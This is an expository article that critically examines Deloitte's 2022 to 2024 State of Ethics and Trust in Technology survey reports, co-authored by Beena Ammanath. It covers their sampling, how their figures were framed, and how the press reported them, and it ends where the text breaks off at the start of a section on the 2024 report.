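# Beena Ammanath and Deloitte's State of Ethics and Trust in Technology reports

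## Who made the reports and how the surveys were done

Deloitte's *State of Ethics and Trust in Technology* reports are about how companies handle the ethics of new technologies. The firm published them in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Beena Ammanath, a specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) and data at Deloitte, is an author of all three. For each report, Deloitte surveyed between 1,700 and 1,850 business and technical staff, most of them in North America. It asked whether their employers had ethical principles for technologies such as AI, blockchain and robotics, and what the employers did to apply them.

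### Deloitte, Ammanath and the case for acting early

Deloitte is a network of firms that sell audit, consulting, tax and advisory services. In its press release for the third edition, *Concerns Around Ethical Risks of Generative AI Remain High Amid Increased Adoption* (2024), Deloitte said it had about 457,000 staff and served nearly 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

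The surveys came from the Technology Trust Ethics (TTE) practice at Deloitte US. MarTech Series' *Deloitte Survey*, a reprint of the 2022 launch announcement, places the practice in the firm's Purpose Office. The practice's stated aims were to bring ethical decision-making into technology, build trust in technology and spread the benefits more fairly. Deloitte had run a similar programme before. In 2021, Bannister and Sierra's *Ethical technology is a team sport* described the firm's Trustworthy and Ethical Technology team, which Bannister led, and an "ethical tech check" that another Deloitte team ran on its own products.

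Ammanath led the TTE practice when the 2022 and 2023 editions came out. She also headed the Global Deloitte AI Institute, which publishes the firm's research on AI. The 2024 edition lists her as head of that institute and Trustworthy AI leader, but not as TTE leader. Before Deloitte, she worked for General Electric, Bank of America, Thomson Reuters and other large companies, according to Deloitte's profile.

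Ammanath had made her views public before the first survey, and they are easy to find in the questionnaires. In *Thinking Through the Ethics of New Tech…Before There's a Problem* (November 2021), she advised companies to put one person in charge of technology ethics, with authority as well as responsibility. Deloitte later asked about chief ethics officers in all three surveys. Her book for executives, *Trustworthy AI*, published in early 2022, treats the ethics of AI as a business risk that managers can control.

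Ammanath's fullest case for acting before regulators do is a January 2023 article in *Fortune*, published a month after the first edition. Ammanath (2023) argued that self-regulation fills the gap between innovation and government rules. In her view, companies should not wait for governments to tell them how to govern their AI, because those that govern it themselves will be readier for regulation and get more from the money they have already spent.

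Deloitte made the same case in the reports, but in 2023 it also gave a counterexample. Cryptocurrency companies had worked under little regulation, and the industry crashed in 2022 after what Deloitte called "serious ethical missteps" by some of them. The surveys can't settle the argument because Deloitte asked what companies had in place, and did not measure whether companies with principles did less harm or earned more. The 2023 edition cites an Investopedia article for the claim that ethical companies are more profitable.

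### The technologies and the principles

Deloitte used the same seven groups of "emerging technologies" throughout. Cognitive technologies covers all AI, including machine learning and bots, and from 2023 Deloitte also listed generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Digital reality includes virtual and augmented reality, speech recognition and computer vision. Ambient experiences covers wearables, voice assistants and similar devices in people's surroundings. Autonomous vehicles includes vehicles that travel by road, air or sea. Quantum computing covers simulation, search and other uses of quantum computers. Distributed ledgers covers blockchain, cryptocurrencies and non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which record ownership of digital items. Robotics includes robotic process automation, which is software that does routine office tasks.

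Deloitte's technology categories overlap. Computer vision and speech recognition are AI by most definitions, but Deloitte put them under digital reality, and its ambient experiences category includes wearables that run on machine learning. A figure for technologies "other than AI" therefore also covers some AI.

The TTE framework is Deloitte's list of seven principles for trustworthy technology, and the surveys had respondents rank them by importance. In Deloitte's definitions, slightly shortened, they are:

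- **Safe and secure:** the technology has protection against risks of physical, emotional, environmental or digital harm.
- **Private:** the company respects users' privacy, keeps to the stated use of their data, and lets them opt in or out of sharing it.
- **Responsible:** people create and operate the technology in a socially responsible way.
- **Robust and reliable:** it gives consistent, accurate results and recovers quickly from disruption and misuse.
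- **Transparent and explainable:** users understand how the technology works on them, above all in decisions, and can inspect those decisions.
- **Accountable:** policies settle who answers for decisions that the technology makes or informs.
- **Fair and impartial:** its design and operation aim at equitable access and outcomes.

How reliable an AI tool needs to be depends on its use. In her summary of *Trustworthy AI*, Ammanath imagines a tool that recognises people. One company uses it in a self-driving car to avoid pedestrians, and another uses it in a stadium to count visits to the concession stands. An error rate that would hardly matter at the stadium could kill someone on the road. Ammanath concludes that no single set of rules will fit every use of AI. Deloitte applied the same idea to whole technologies in its reports, which is why it asked whether companies had principles specific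 to each one. This is a much stricter test than asking whether they had a code of ethics.

The framework grew out of Deloitte's earlier work on AI. In 2020 Deloitte introduced a Trustworthy AI framework with six dimensions. By the time ZDNET interviewed Ammanath for *How Deloitte navigates ethics in the AI-driven workforce*, it had seven, which match the TTE principles almost word for word. The TTE list also changed slightly, which affects comparisons of rankings across editions. The 2023 edition adds three principles (collaborative, adaptable and controlled), while the 2024 chart of rankings includes only the seven that appeared every year.

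### The samples

For the 2022 report, Deloitte started with hypotheses and background reading, interviewed 19 industry specialists, and based its questionnaire on those interviews. It followed much the same order in 2023. In 2024 it conducted the interviews and the survey in parallel, and the survey ran from 2 April to 14 May. The 2022 and 2023 reports don't give survey dates.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
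|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | 51 | 64 | 61 |
| Respondents | 1,794 | 1,716 (1,717 in the 2024 edition) | 1,848 |
| Interviews | 19 specialists | 17 outside specialists, 9 from Deloitte | 15 outside specialists, 11 from Deloitte |
| North American respondents | 1,159 (65%) | 1,100 (64%) | 1,312 (71%) |
| Technical / business roles | 71% / 29% | 60% / 40% | about even |

The regional counts in the 2023 edition add up to 1,716, so the later figure of 1,717 is probably an error. A more important discrepancy is that Deloitte's 2023 summary described the interviewees as "26 specialists across industries", but the methods page at the back shows that nine of them sat on the TTE practice's own steering committee.

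Technology, media and telecommunications companies employed 44% of the 2024 respondents, and a little under half in the earlier years. The rest came mainly from health care and life sciences, finance, consumer businesses, and energy and industry. All respondents developed, used or managed emerging technologies at work. The reports describe them as business and technical professionals, some of them part-time, with general management as one job function among several. Not all were executives, though Deloitte sometimes gave that impression. The press release for the second edition, *Many Executives Uncertain if Their Organizations Have Ethical Standards for Generative AI* (2023), presents the survey as an "executive survey", and in another Deloitte release Ammanath described the first sample as "nearly 1,800 executives".

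### What such a survey can show

Deloitte does not state in any edition how it recruited its respondents, what share of the people it approached took part, whether it weighted the answers, or what margin of error applies. In 2024 it thanked Gerson Lehrman Group, a company that finds professionals for clients' interviews and surveys, but did not say what the group had done. Deloitte did disclose that an independent research company ran its short online poll of 100 senior executives, *Leadership, governance, and workforce decision-making about ethical AI* (2024).

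The 2022 and 2023 editions call their samples a "statistically significant population", a phrase with no standard meaning. Statistical significance describes a result, such as a difference between two groups that chance would seldom produce, and even a large sample can be unrepresentative. Even if Deloitte had drawn its respondents at random, the usual 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50 would be 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of respondents. This gives about 2.3 percentage points for the 2024 sample. The margin for a change between 2023 and 2024 is about 3.3 points, so smaller changes could be due to chance. The 2024 edition also gives separate results for some small groups, for which the margin is much larger. It is 17 points for the 33 respondents in East Asia and 24 points for the 17 in Generation Z. These margins don't include the error that comes from failing to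 reach certain kinds of people.

The reports also often present individual respondents as companies. A 2023 chart titled "Percentage of companies surveyed with standards specific to given emerging technologies" actually counts employees. Several respondents may work for the same company, and Deloitte does not say how many companies the samples cover. If 40 respondents worked for one large firm, its policy would count 40 times.

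An employee's answer doesn't establish what the employer's policies are. A programmer may never have heard of principles that the legal department wrote two years ago, and a manager may think the company has more policies than it does. So the surveys measure awareness and opinion along with practice. They are still useful, because principles that staff don't know about are unlikely to guide their work with a technology, and "unsure" is informative if it is read as a sign of low awareness.

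Comparisons over time need the most care, because Deloitte drew a new sample for each edition and its make-up shifted. Technical staff fell from 71% of respondents to about half in two years. The share of respondents from North America rose by about seven percentage points between 2023 and 2024. In 2024, 63% of North Americans wanted government to play a larger role in setting ethical standards, compared with 86% of respondents elsewhere. With a 23-point gap, a seven-point rise in the North American share would lower overall support by about 1.6 points. Overall support fell by two points, from 71% in 2023 to 69% in 2024, so the change in the sample could account for most of that fall.

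### Deloitte's stake in the answers

Deloitte sells advice on the problem it was measuring, so a finding that most companies lack principles is good for its business. In a 2020 company announcement carried by AIwire (2020), the firm is described as helping clients "drive Trustworthy AI", and Ammanath promises to help them navigate AI ethics. The World Economic Forum's *Ethics by Design* (2020), which Deloitte helped write, mentions the firm's "Trustworthy & Ethical Tech offering". Deloitte also used Ammanath's book to promote its brand, giving away copies of what it called "our best-selling Trustworthy AI book". The 2022 and 2023 reports close by pointing readers to the TTE framework, which the 2024 edition describes as proprietary.

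In the methods pages of its 2022 and 2023 reports, Deloitte wrote that it had analysed the data to "validate hypotheses and support the white paper's key arguments". Researchers normally start with hypotheses, but they are supposed to test them in ways that could prove them wrong. Deloitte seems to have settled on its arguments first, though the wording may just be careless. The 2024 report does not include this line.

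Deloitte's reports disclose more than many corporate surveys do, and none of this means that the firm invented or altered its figures. Each edition names its authors and gives the sample size, the number of respondents by region and their profile by industry, revenue, function and role. Many charts show the answers to a single question, and in 2024 most of these include the question's wording and the number of people who answered it. Without those details, nobody outside the firm could work out how the extra North American respondents affected the results.

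The sponsor's interest is more likely to show in which results were chosen and how they were framed. Deloitte's best-known figures combine respondents who said their company had no ethical principles with those who did not know, which makes the gap look wider than the "no" answers alone would. Deloitte printed the two groups separately for its main question on ethical standards in 2024, but printed only the total for its headline figure in 2022.

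## The 2022 report: few principles for technologies other than AI

The first edition came out in December 2022, when generative AI was only starting to reach most companies. Deloitte wanted it to concentrate on technologies that companies had done less with so far, rather than mainly on AI. A year later, Deloitte explained that AI had seemed "relatively stable" for five years, so the first report had looked broadly at technologies such as autonomous vehicles, blockchain and quantum computing. This focus helps explain why the best-known result of 2022 excludes AI.

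### Where respondents saw risk and benefit

When Deloitte asked which technologies had the most potential for serious ethical risk, cognitive technologies, which include AI, got 41% of the answers, followed by digital reality (16%) and distributed ledgers (13%). Cognitive technologies also led on potential for social good with 33%, ahead of digital reality (14%) and autonomous vehicles (11%).

These figures measure relative worry, because respondents chose among seven groups. Someone who thought AI only slightly risky would still pick it if the other six seemed safer, and someone who thought AI very dangerous would not pick it if quantum computing seemed worse. The figures therefore don't show that 41% of respondents thought AI dangerous, or that 59% thought it safe.

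An earlier Deloitte survey, the third edition of *State of AI in the Enterprise*, came closer to measuring worry. In it, 95% of respondents, all from organisations that had adopted AI, had concerns about its ethical risks. But "concerns" can mean anything from mild unease to alarm, so that figure doesn't show how dangerous they thought AI was either.

Deloitte's categories also overlap, which makes the ranking less clear. Deloitte classed computer vision as digital reality, and the current misuses it listed from its interviews included repressive states using computer vision to discriminate against parts of their populations. Some of the 16% who chose digital reality may have been worried about uses of AI such as this.

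### From 87% to "nearly 90%"

The 2022 report's central finding is that 87% of respondents had no specific ethical principles for emerging technologies other than cognitive technologies, or were unsure whether they had any. An accompanying chart gives the share of companies with standards for each technology: 6% for digital reality, 5% for ambient experiences, and 4% each for quantum computing, distributed ledgers, autonomous vehicles and robotics. These shares add up to 27%, but only 13% of respondents had such principles. If the chart counts all respondents, companies with principles had them for about two technologies on average.

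Deloitte did not say whether it asked only people whose companies used the technology. A bank that owns no drones has no reason to write principles for them, so a low figure for autonomous vehicles may mostly mean that few of the companies worked with any.

Deloitte also didn't give a matching figure for AI. It argued that cognitive technologies had the most developed principles, and pointed to published guidance, including a Harvard comparison of 36 documents on AI principles and a standard on algorithmic bias that the engineering association IEEE was drafting. Companies could have adopted that guidance in 2022, but its existence doesn't show how many had.

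Deloitte's launch announcement dropped qualifications from the finding. Its headline, as MarTech Series reprinted it, was "Nearly 90% of Respondents Lack Ethical Guidelines When Designing and Using Emerging Technologies". Rounding up from 87% was harmless, but Deloitte also counted people who were unsure as lacking guidelines and left out the exception for AI, although the announcement defined emerging technology to include AI. The first paragraph restored the exception but didn't mention the unsure answers. It also replaced "specific ethical principles" with "framework", which made the gap sound much larger.

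Some journalists consulted the report itself. Esther Shein reported the 87% correctly in *Ethical principles governing emerging tech are lacking in most organizations* (2022), though the headline referred to organisations instead of respondents. eDiscovery Today's *State of Ethics and Trust in Technology Report* opened with the "nearly 90%" version and gave the exact wording further down. CIO Dive kept the exception for AI but wrote that more than four in five companies "lack" principles. The Consulting Report dropped both qualifications and stated that 90% of those surveyed had no ethics framework for emerging technologies.

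Ammanath, who co-wrote the report, used the same simplification in a Deloitte press release of 17 January 2023. She said that businesses were moving ahead with emerging technology while "90% lack a framework" for developing and using it ethically.

### Four approaches to ethics

Other answers in the survey make it hard to believe that nine in ten respondents had no ethical guidelines. Deloitte also asked how companies defined and met ethical principles, and sorted the answers into four approaches. 27% of respondents said their company's approach was to comply with laws and outside standards. Another 29% said their company relied on its culture, meaning its values and its formal and informal habits. A further 27% had standards of conduct, which set out the professional duties of staff. Only 16% said their company defined ethical standards specific to itself and its products and services.

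The four shares add up to 99%, so almost every respondent reported some approach, although a few may have picked the closest option. Most respondents counted in the headline figure probably worked under a code of conduct or legal rules. They lacked, or didn't know about, principles written for a particular technology. The total also suggests that each respondent gave a single answer. If so, a company that used all four approaches would count only once, and the 16% would understate how many had specific standards.

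Deloitte favoured the fourth approach, specific standards, because the technologies differ so much. Compliance can't help much where regulators haven't yet written rules, as was the case for several of the newer technologies in 2022. Standards of conduct are mainly about people. Deloitte's examples in the second edition, a year later, were discrimination, conflicts of interest, insider trading and bribery. A rule against bribery doesn't help an engineer decide what a headset should record. The second edition called specific standards "arguably the most ethically robust" of the four approaches.

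In the 2022 report, Deloitte attributed the slow progress of regulators and standards bodies mainly to the difficulty and expense of writing detailed rules for technologies that keep changing. It didn't acknowledge that companies writing their own rules face the same problem with fewer people, and must also keep those rules up to date. Deloitte reported that only 47% of respondents whose companies had broad principles for emerging technology updated them at least once a year.

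The 47% figure is doubtful. A chart of 2022 figures in the second edition shows 43% updating their principles at least quarterly and another 51% annually, about 94% in total. The 47% may be a share of all respondents and the 94% a share of those whose companies had principles, but Deloitte did not explain the difference.

### The blockchain example

To show why principles for one technology may not suit another, Deloitte described a major company that develops blockchain technology. An executive there said the company had no ethical principles for blockchain and loosely applied its AI principles, including user safety.

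With most AI products, a company can act on that principle after something goes wrong. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its operator can filter the answers, retrain the model or switch it off. But if someone posts illegal material or a private person's home address on a public blockchain, the company that built the software usually can't remove it, a problem the executive recognised but had no solution for. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers copy. Each new block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow, and the other computers reject the altered copy.

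The example is a good one, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Deloitte drew. Users of a blockchain need safety as much as users of a chatbot do, but the remedy differs. A company that can't delete an entry has to control what goes into the record. It could, for instance, keep personal data in an ordinary database and put only a hash of it on the blockchain. The broad principle still applies, but the company needs separate rules for putting it into practice with each technology.

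This reading also fits Deloitte's practice better. Deloitte offers one framework of seven principles for every emerging technology, and tells companies to treat it as a starting point for their own frameworks. One of the seven, privacy, requires companies to keep data no longer than its stated purpose needs, which is very hard to reconcile with a permanent record.

Grace Trinidad, a research director at the market research firm IDC, agreed with Deloitte's general point. She told CIO Dive that a blanket set of ethical considerations would not adequately address the differences between technologies.

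### Policy and practice

Deloitte warned that written principles would be "merely decorative" unless companies built them into daily work. Some of the most useful results in the report came from its questions about daily work.

| Practice at the respondent's company, 2022 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Has a technology review board | 79% |
| Shares good practice internally to spot ethical issues | 64% |
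| Reviews the ethics of all proposed technology | 48% |
| Reviews the ethics of all existing technology | 40% |
| Uses diverse focus groups to find ethical problems | 33% |
| Uses ethics measures in performance reviews | 32% |
| Reviews ethical concerns with other companies | 31% |
| Offers role-playing exercises in ethics training | 30% |

Most companies already had somewhere to discuss ethics, since 79% of respondents had a technology review board. 48% reported an ethics review of proposed technology, so at least 31% had a board but did not report such a review. For reviews of existing technology, the same was true of at least 39%. These companies could add ethical questions to a meeting they already hold, which is much easier than setting up a new body. Reviews after launch matter because customers find uses that the designers never considered.

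Seventy-two percent of respondents spent less than five hours a year on technology ethics training. That leaves little time to cover even two or three of the seven technology groups properly. Hours are a crude measure, though, since a short session on a real case may teach more than a long online course.

Deloitte's boldest claim was that tracking ethics measures in performance reviews can help companies identify problems and so reduce them. These measures include a supervisor's rating of an employee's ethical judgement and a count of the improvements the employee has proposed. Deloitte's evidence was that respondents who used such measures said 81% of reported incidents were handled appropriately.

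The 81% can't show that, because Deloitte gave no figure for companies without such measures. If those companies also handled 81% of incidents well, the measures made no difference, and if they handled 90% well, the measures might even have done harm. Deloitte had enough respondents to make the comparison, with roughly 570 whose companies used ethics measures and about 1,200 others. Even a clear gap between the groups wouldn't have proved that the measures caused it, since a company that takes ethics seriously is more likely both to adopt them and to deal with complaints properly.

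The word "identify" raises another problem, because the 81% covers only incidents that somebody reported. If staff notice 1,000 problems and report 100, and the company handles 81 of those well, its success rate is 81%, but it has dealt with only about 8% of the problems. Some of the measures could make this worse. Deloitte's examples include the number of ethical issues relating to an employee's product, as a sign of behaviour to discourage. Employees have a good reason not to record issues if each one hurts their review.

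### What 0% discouragement means

Most respondents (75%) said that flagging ethical concerns was "encouraged and praised" at their companies, while 25% said it got no recognition either way and 0% said it was discouraged.

In the second edition Deloitte reported a figure of 1% and described it as three times the previous year's, so the 2022 figure was not exactly zero. Allowing for rounding, it was between three and nine people out of 1,794. This is still remarkably low, and hard to reconcile with a 2007 study, cited in the first edition, in which one worker in three had left a job over ethical concerns.

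Several things could explain such a low figure. People who met real hostility may have left that employer before the survey. Others may have described official policy, which almost always welcomes concerns, or may never have raised a concern. Discouragement is also seldom a formal rule. If a manager thanks an engineer for a warning and then ships the product unchanged, the engineer may not bother next time, even though nobody openly discouraged them.

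Independent research is less positive. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners recruited through a paid online panel and concluded that practitioners often lack the support they need to deal with ethical problems effectively. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because a third of this smaller sample lived in Africa and the questions were different. But Olson and colleagues asked whether speaking up had any effect, which Deloitte's question about encouragement and praise did not cover.

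### Damage and collaboration

Ammanath discussed the results mainly in terms of business risk. In the launch announcement that MarTech Series reprinted, she said that organisations which ignore or play down ethical issues risk "legal, reputational and organizational damage" that can erode profits and trust. She recommended collaboration among business leaders and others.

To support the warning, the report cited a Chinese drone maker that had come under US investment restrictions over human rights abuses against Uyghurs, and a cryptocurrency lender that went bankrupt and faced lawsuits over practices resembling a Ponzi scheme. It also quoted an outside estimate that ethical missteps had cost technology companies $70 billion in fines and remedies in recent years. These cases show that misconduct can be expensive, but they are weaker evidence that written principles prevent it. A lender willing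 to run something like a Ponzi scheme would probably not have been deterred by a blockchain ethics policy. The survey did not measure losses, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

The survey more strongly supports her call for collaboration. 64% of respondents said their companies shared good practice internally, but only 31% said they worked with other companies on ethical concerns, and 22% with government bodies. Many companies were therefore working out the same problems separately for technologies without settled rules. Deloitte suggested as a model the Partnership on AI, in which Google, Microsoft and other companies work with universities and non-profits.

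Deloitte was a founding sponsor of the World Economic Forum's new Centre for Trustworthy Technology, according to the January 2023 release in which Ammanath quoted the 90% figure. The centre would develop ethical tools and share knowledge between companies and governments, and Deloitte was to have a seat on its board.

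## The 2023 report: generative AI in use, principles uncertain

Deloitte published the second edition in October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Deloitte wrote that the "once-familiar AI ground has shifted tremendously", and listed plagiarism, misinformation, harmful content and the displacement of workers among the new problems. The survey still covered the other six technology groups, but the report discussed generative AI at much greater length. Shein (2023) reported in TechRepublic that the survey took place in June 2023, so the figures describe a very early stage of adoption.

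### Use ahead of principles

Of the respondents, 74% said their company had begun testing generative AI, 65% said it was using the technology internally, and 31% said it was doing so externally, for instance with customers. Only 5% said their company had no plans to use it.

Yet 56% said their company had no ethical principles for using generative AI, or were unsure whether it had any. Deloitte didn't report how many of these people worked at companies that were testing it, but if both questions went to everyone, the overlap is at least 74 + 56 − 100 = 30% of respondents. For internal use the minimum is 21%. For external use there is no minimum, because 31 and 56 add up to less than 100, so it is possible, though unlikely, that every company offering generative AI to customers had principles for it.

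Only 8% of respondents said their company was building generative AI entirely in-house. Another 30% said their company used the public services of major AI platforms, 24% said it used private versions of those services, and 26% said it was developing custom private tools with a platform company. A consultant at a pharmaceutical company told Deloitte that companies that build their own systems can more easily write ethical standards into the specifications. Companies in the other three groups, 80% of the total, had less say over the design, so they depended more on contracts and rules for their own staff.

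Deloitte recommended that a company explore possible uses and choose a platform, then set principles and policies, train its staff and run pilots that it can cancel. It also recommended auditing the product after launch. Deloitte put principles before pilots, but at least three in ten respondents worked at companies that were already testing generative AI without any principles the respondents knew of.

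### How "no" became "don't know"

The 56% combined respondents who answered "no" with those who were unsure, and Deloitte did not publish the two figures separately in 2023. In its press release, Deloitte said that 56% of respondents "don't know or are unsure" if their organisations had ethical standards for generative AI, which left out those who had answered "no". Deloitte also replaced "principles" with "standards" in the release, although in the report it advised defining principles before writing standards.

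Several journalists followed the release's account. Shein wrote that 56% didn't know whether they had ethical standards in place, and HRO Today repeated Deloitte's phrase. ZDNET's *Do companies have ethical guidelines for AI use?* had "unsure" in the headline but quoted the report's full wording in the article. FM magazine's *Employees 'unsure' of company ethics guidelines for AI* also corrected its headline in the text. A year earlier, Deloitte had made the opposite mistake when its launch announcement counted unsure respondents as lacking guidelines.

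The two problems need different remedies. A company without principles needs a senior person to decide that it should have them, and people who understand the technology to write them. Writing more principles won't help if staff haven't heard of the existing ones. Suppose a hospital forbids staff to paste patient records into public chatbots, but announces the rule only on an intranet page. A nurse who never saw the page may paste records in anyway, so the hospital needs better training or a warning on the screen.

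Deloitte made this distinction in the third edition, treating "unsure" answers as a sign of poor communication and attributing missing standards to causes such as a lack of support from leaders. The 2023 total of 56% combines "no" and "unsure" answers, so it doesn't show which problem was more common.

### What respondents worried about

The share of respondents who named cognitive technologies as the greatest ethical risk rose from 41% in 2022 to 57% in 2023. The share who thought these technologies had the most potential for social good also rose, from 33% to 39%. The 16-point rise in the first share is too large to be chance, and the change in the sample can't explain it alone. The proportion of technical staff fell by 11 points, which could have moved the total by at most 11 points, and only if every business respondent had chosen cognitive technologies and no technical respondent had.

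Because respondents were choosing from a list, a larger share for AI meant a smaller combined share for other technologies. Distributed ledgers fell from 13% to 6%, according to Deloitte's 2024 three-year comparison. That drop moved quantum computing into the top three for risk, although its share had risen only one point, to 9%. An AI specialist Deloitte interviewed thought quantum computing was "still far out from real maturity".

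For generative AI, Deloitte asked about nine specific concerns:

| Concern about generative AI, 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Data privacy | 22% |
| Transparency | 14% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) | 12% |
| Intellectual property and copyright | 12% |
| Data provenance (where the data came from) | 12% |
| Hallucinations (false information that a model makes up) | 9% |
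| Authentic experiences (telling human work from AI output) | 8% |
| Job displacement | 7% |
| Static data (out-of-date or isolated data) | 3% |

Privacy is a concern because language models can reveal personal information from their training data, and attackers can write queries to extract it. One interviewee's company hired an outside firm whose software turns a sample of real data into an artificial dataset with no link to the original.

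These figures are probably shares of all the top-three picks respondents made. Deloitte described them as the shares of respondents who put each issue in their top three, but that can't be right, because they add up to 99% and would add up to about 300% if everyone had picked three. If they are shares of all picks, about 66% of respondents had privacy in their top three, rather than 22%, and about 21% had job displacement. The 2024 results fit this reading. In that year 72% of respondents put privacy in their top three, which is 24% of all picks, and 40% put it first.

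The list of options also affected the ranking. Bias was not a separate option, and Deloitte discussed it under data provenance. Worries about training data were spread across several options, which split the answers.

The low level of concern about job displacement fits what respondents reported about their own companies. When asked what happened to workers displaced by generative AI, 49% said the workers moved to other roles with retraining, 13% said they moved without retraining, and 11% said they lost their jobs. The other 27% said no workers were displaced. CFO Brew's *AI is top of mind in Deloitte's latest ethical tech survey* (2023) suggested that the moves to other roles might explain why so few people were concerned.

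Deloitte went further in its press release, presenting the results as "countering common perceptions that emerging technology will eliminate jobs". The survey is too weak to support that claim because respondents described what their company did, not how many workers it affected, so a company that retrained five people counts the same as one that retrained 5,000. The survey also did not reach people who had lost their jobs and not found new ones. Among respondents who reported any displacement, 15% said the workers were dismissed.

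### The ranking of principles

Deloitte reported that responsibility was the most important principle for organisations in 2023, "as with last year". But safe and secure had led in 2022, and responsibility had come third. Deloitte's *Ethical technology* (2022), a web summary of the first edition, gives the same order. The second edition's own comparison chart also has safe and secure ahead in 2022:

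| Importance to the organisation | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 16% | 24% | +8 | +50% |
| Safe and secure | 20% | 22% | +2 | +10% |
| Transparent and explainable | 14% | 15% | +1 | +7% |
| Robust and reliable | 15% | 12% | −3 | −20% |
| Accountable | 9% | 11% | +2 | +22% |
| Fair and impartial | 7% | 9% | +2 | +29% |
| Private | 19% | 7% | −12 | −63% |

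The mistake may come from respondents' personal rankings, which Deloitte collected separately. The 2023 chart appears to give responsibility 26% in the 2022 personal rankings, enough for first place. The 2022 report had put the figure at 14%, and Deloitte didn't explain the change.

Deloitte also made some small changes look large by reporting them as a percentage of the old share instead of in percentage points. Fairness rose two points, from 7% to 9%, but Deloitte printed this as "+40%" and called it the greatest change of the year. The rounded shares give an increase of 29%, though the unrounded ones could give 40%. Either way, it wasn't the greatest change, because responsibility rose more and privacy fell more. Deloitte also gave "+26%" for safe and secure, which rounding can't explain.

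Elsewhere in the same edition, Deloitte reported percentage-point changes as percentages. The share of respondents whose companies gave outsiders a way to report ethical concerns rose from 45% to 57%, which Deloitte called "a 12% increase". The rise was 12 percentage points, or 27% in relative terms. Readers need the original shares to see how big each change was.

The fall in privacy, from 19% to 7%, is the strangest result, since privacy topped the concerns about generative AI in the same survey. The two answers are compatible because the first concerns the employer's priorities across all emerging technologies, while the second concerns worries about generative AI alone. Someone may fear that a chatbot will leak customer data and still report that the company puts safety first. Some respondents may also have counted leaks under "safe and secure", which covers digital harm.

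None of this explains such a large fall in one year. Deloitte pointed to studies suggesting that consumers see data sharing as unavoidable, but consumers' attitudes needn't match companies' priorities and seldom change so fast. Deloitte also revised the 2022 figures without explanation, so a change in how it asked the question or counted the answers is at least as likely to be the cause.

### What the 72% covers

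Another chart in the second edition covers only respondents whose companies had defined principles for particular technologies. Of these, 72% reported standards specific to cognitive technologies, 48% for digital reality and 45% for ambient experiences. Deloitte mentioned the restriction in the text but not in the chart's title, and did not say how many respondents remained. Comparing the 48% for digital reality with the 6% reported in 2022 could therefore exaggerate how quickly companies wrote standards.

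Other results limit how large the chart's group can be. In 2023, 89% of respondents had no specific principles for technologies other than AI, or were unsure, compared with 87% in 2022. The other 11% had some. If 48% of the chart's group had standards for digital reality, the group can be at most about 23% of all respondents, because 48% of 23% is 11%. The 72% for AI is therefore at most about 17% of all respondents.

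The true figure may be even lower. The share of respondents whose companies mainly relied on specific ethical standards fell from 16% to about 11%. If the chart covers only these people, the 72% would represent just 8% of all respondents. The figure for digital reality would be 5%, close to the 6% of 2022, so there would have been no rush.

Ammanath gave Shein clearer figures. About 49% of respondents said their organisation had ethical principles for AI, and 11% said it had specific principles for other emerging technologies. The 49% must come from a different question than the chart, perhaps one that accepted general principles for AI.

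### Feared damage and unheard warnings

Deloitte asked respondents which kind of damage from ethical missteps would be most severe for their organisation. Reputational damage was the most common answer, at 38%, followed by human damage, such as discrimination or violations of privacy, at 27%. Regulatory penalties got 17%, and financial damage and employee dissatisfaction got 9% each. The figure for financial damage may understate concern about money, since a bad reputation reduces sales and regulators impose fines. To show the cost of missteps, Deloitte cited an estimate that workplace misconduct cost US businesses $20 billion in 2021, but that figure covers misconduct in general rather than technology specifically.

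A company can prevent such damage only if warnings reach someone with the power to act. In the survey, 72% of respondents thought middle managers passed concerns about technology upward appropriately, but only 59% of Generation Z respondents did. Deloitte didn't report how many Generation Z respondents there were. If there were as few as the 17 in the 2024 sample, the 13-point gap could easily be due to chance.

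Across the whole sample, the share who said their company "encouraged and praised" people for flagging ethical concerns fell from 75% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, while the share who described a neutral response rose from 25% to 31%. This decline is a firmer warning sign, but Deloitte drew attention to the tiny share who said their company discouraged people from doing so.

Deloitte suggested that younger staff might distrust official messages because they suspect "ethics washing", advertising good ethics without changing what the company does, but it reported no survey question that tested this. It advised companies to give ethics teams enough resources, support from leaders and proper authority. In the survey, 56% of respondents said their company had no process for reviewing the ethics of new technology, and only 15% spent more than a day a year on training in technology ethics.

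### Ammanath's reading and Deloitte's own practice

Ammanath told Shein that companies were adopting generative AI faster than they were developing ethical principles for it. She wanted the two to happen together. The survey shows a gap, with 74% testing the technology and only 44% sure that their company had principles. But it can't show whether adoption was growing faster than principles, because the 2022 report has no figures for generative AI.

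In the press release, Ammanath urged companies to work together to identify risks and "establish governance up front". Only 27% of survey respondents said their companies worked with other businesses on ethical concerns, down from 31% in 2022, although Deloitte described the share as "unchanged".

Ammanath told Shein that privacy controls have to come from the organisation, not the technology. This is sound advice for a company whose staff use public chatbots, but it goes too far, because the developer decides what a service stores and whether it trains on customers' data. Many companies paid for private versions to get better protection.

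Ammanath told ZDNET that her team had released a basic training course in 2023 to help Deloitte employees spot and reduce the ethical risks of technology. In an earlier interview with Protocol about her book, she said every employee, such as a marketing intern evaluating a recruitment tool, should know what questions to ask about an AI tool and whom to call if the answers aren't good enough. She also proposed that project plans, which usually estimate the return on an investment, include how the project could go wrong and whom it might leave behind.

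In the Protocol interview, Kate Kaye asked whether this happened on Deloitte's $106 million contract to build an AI development platform for the Pentagon. Ammanath said she didn't do client work, but teams serving clients came to her for advice. Kaye doubted that the advice reached the clients. Ammanath said she knew that teams were having the conversations and describing what could go wrong, but she gave no example of a project that Deloitte had changed or turned down as a result.

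## The 2024 report, the executive surveys and what followed

Deloitte published the third edition in September 2024. In it, 78% of respondents said their company used generative AI internally, up from 65% in 2023, and 47% said it did so externally, up from 31%. Deloitte also wrote that 94% had generative AI "in use", but that figure includes companies still developing, testing or piloting it, and only 12% reported wide-scale use.

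### More optimism about AI, and about as much worry

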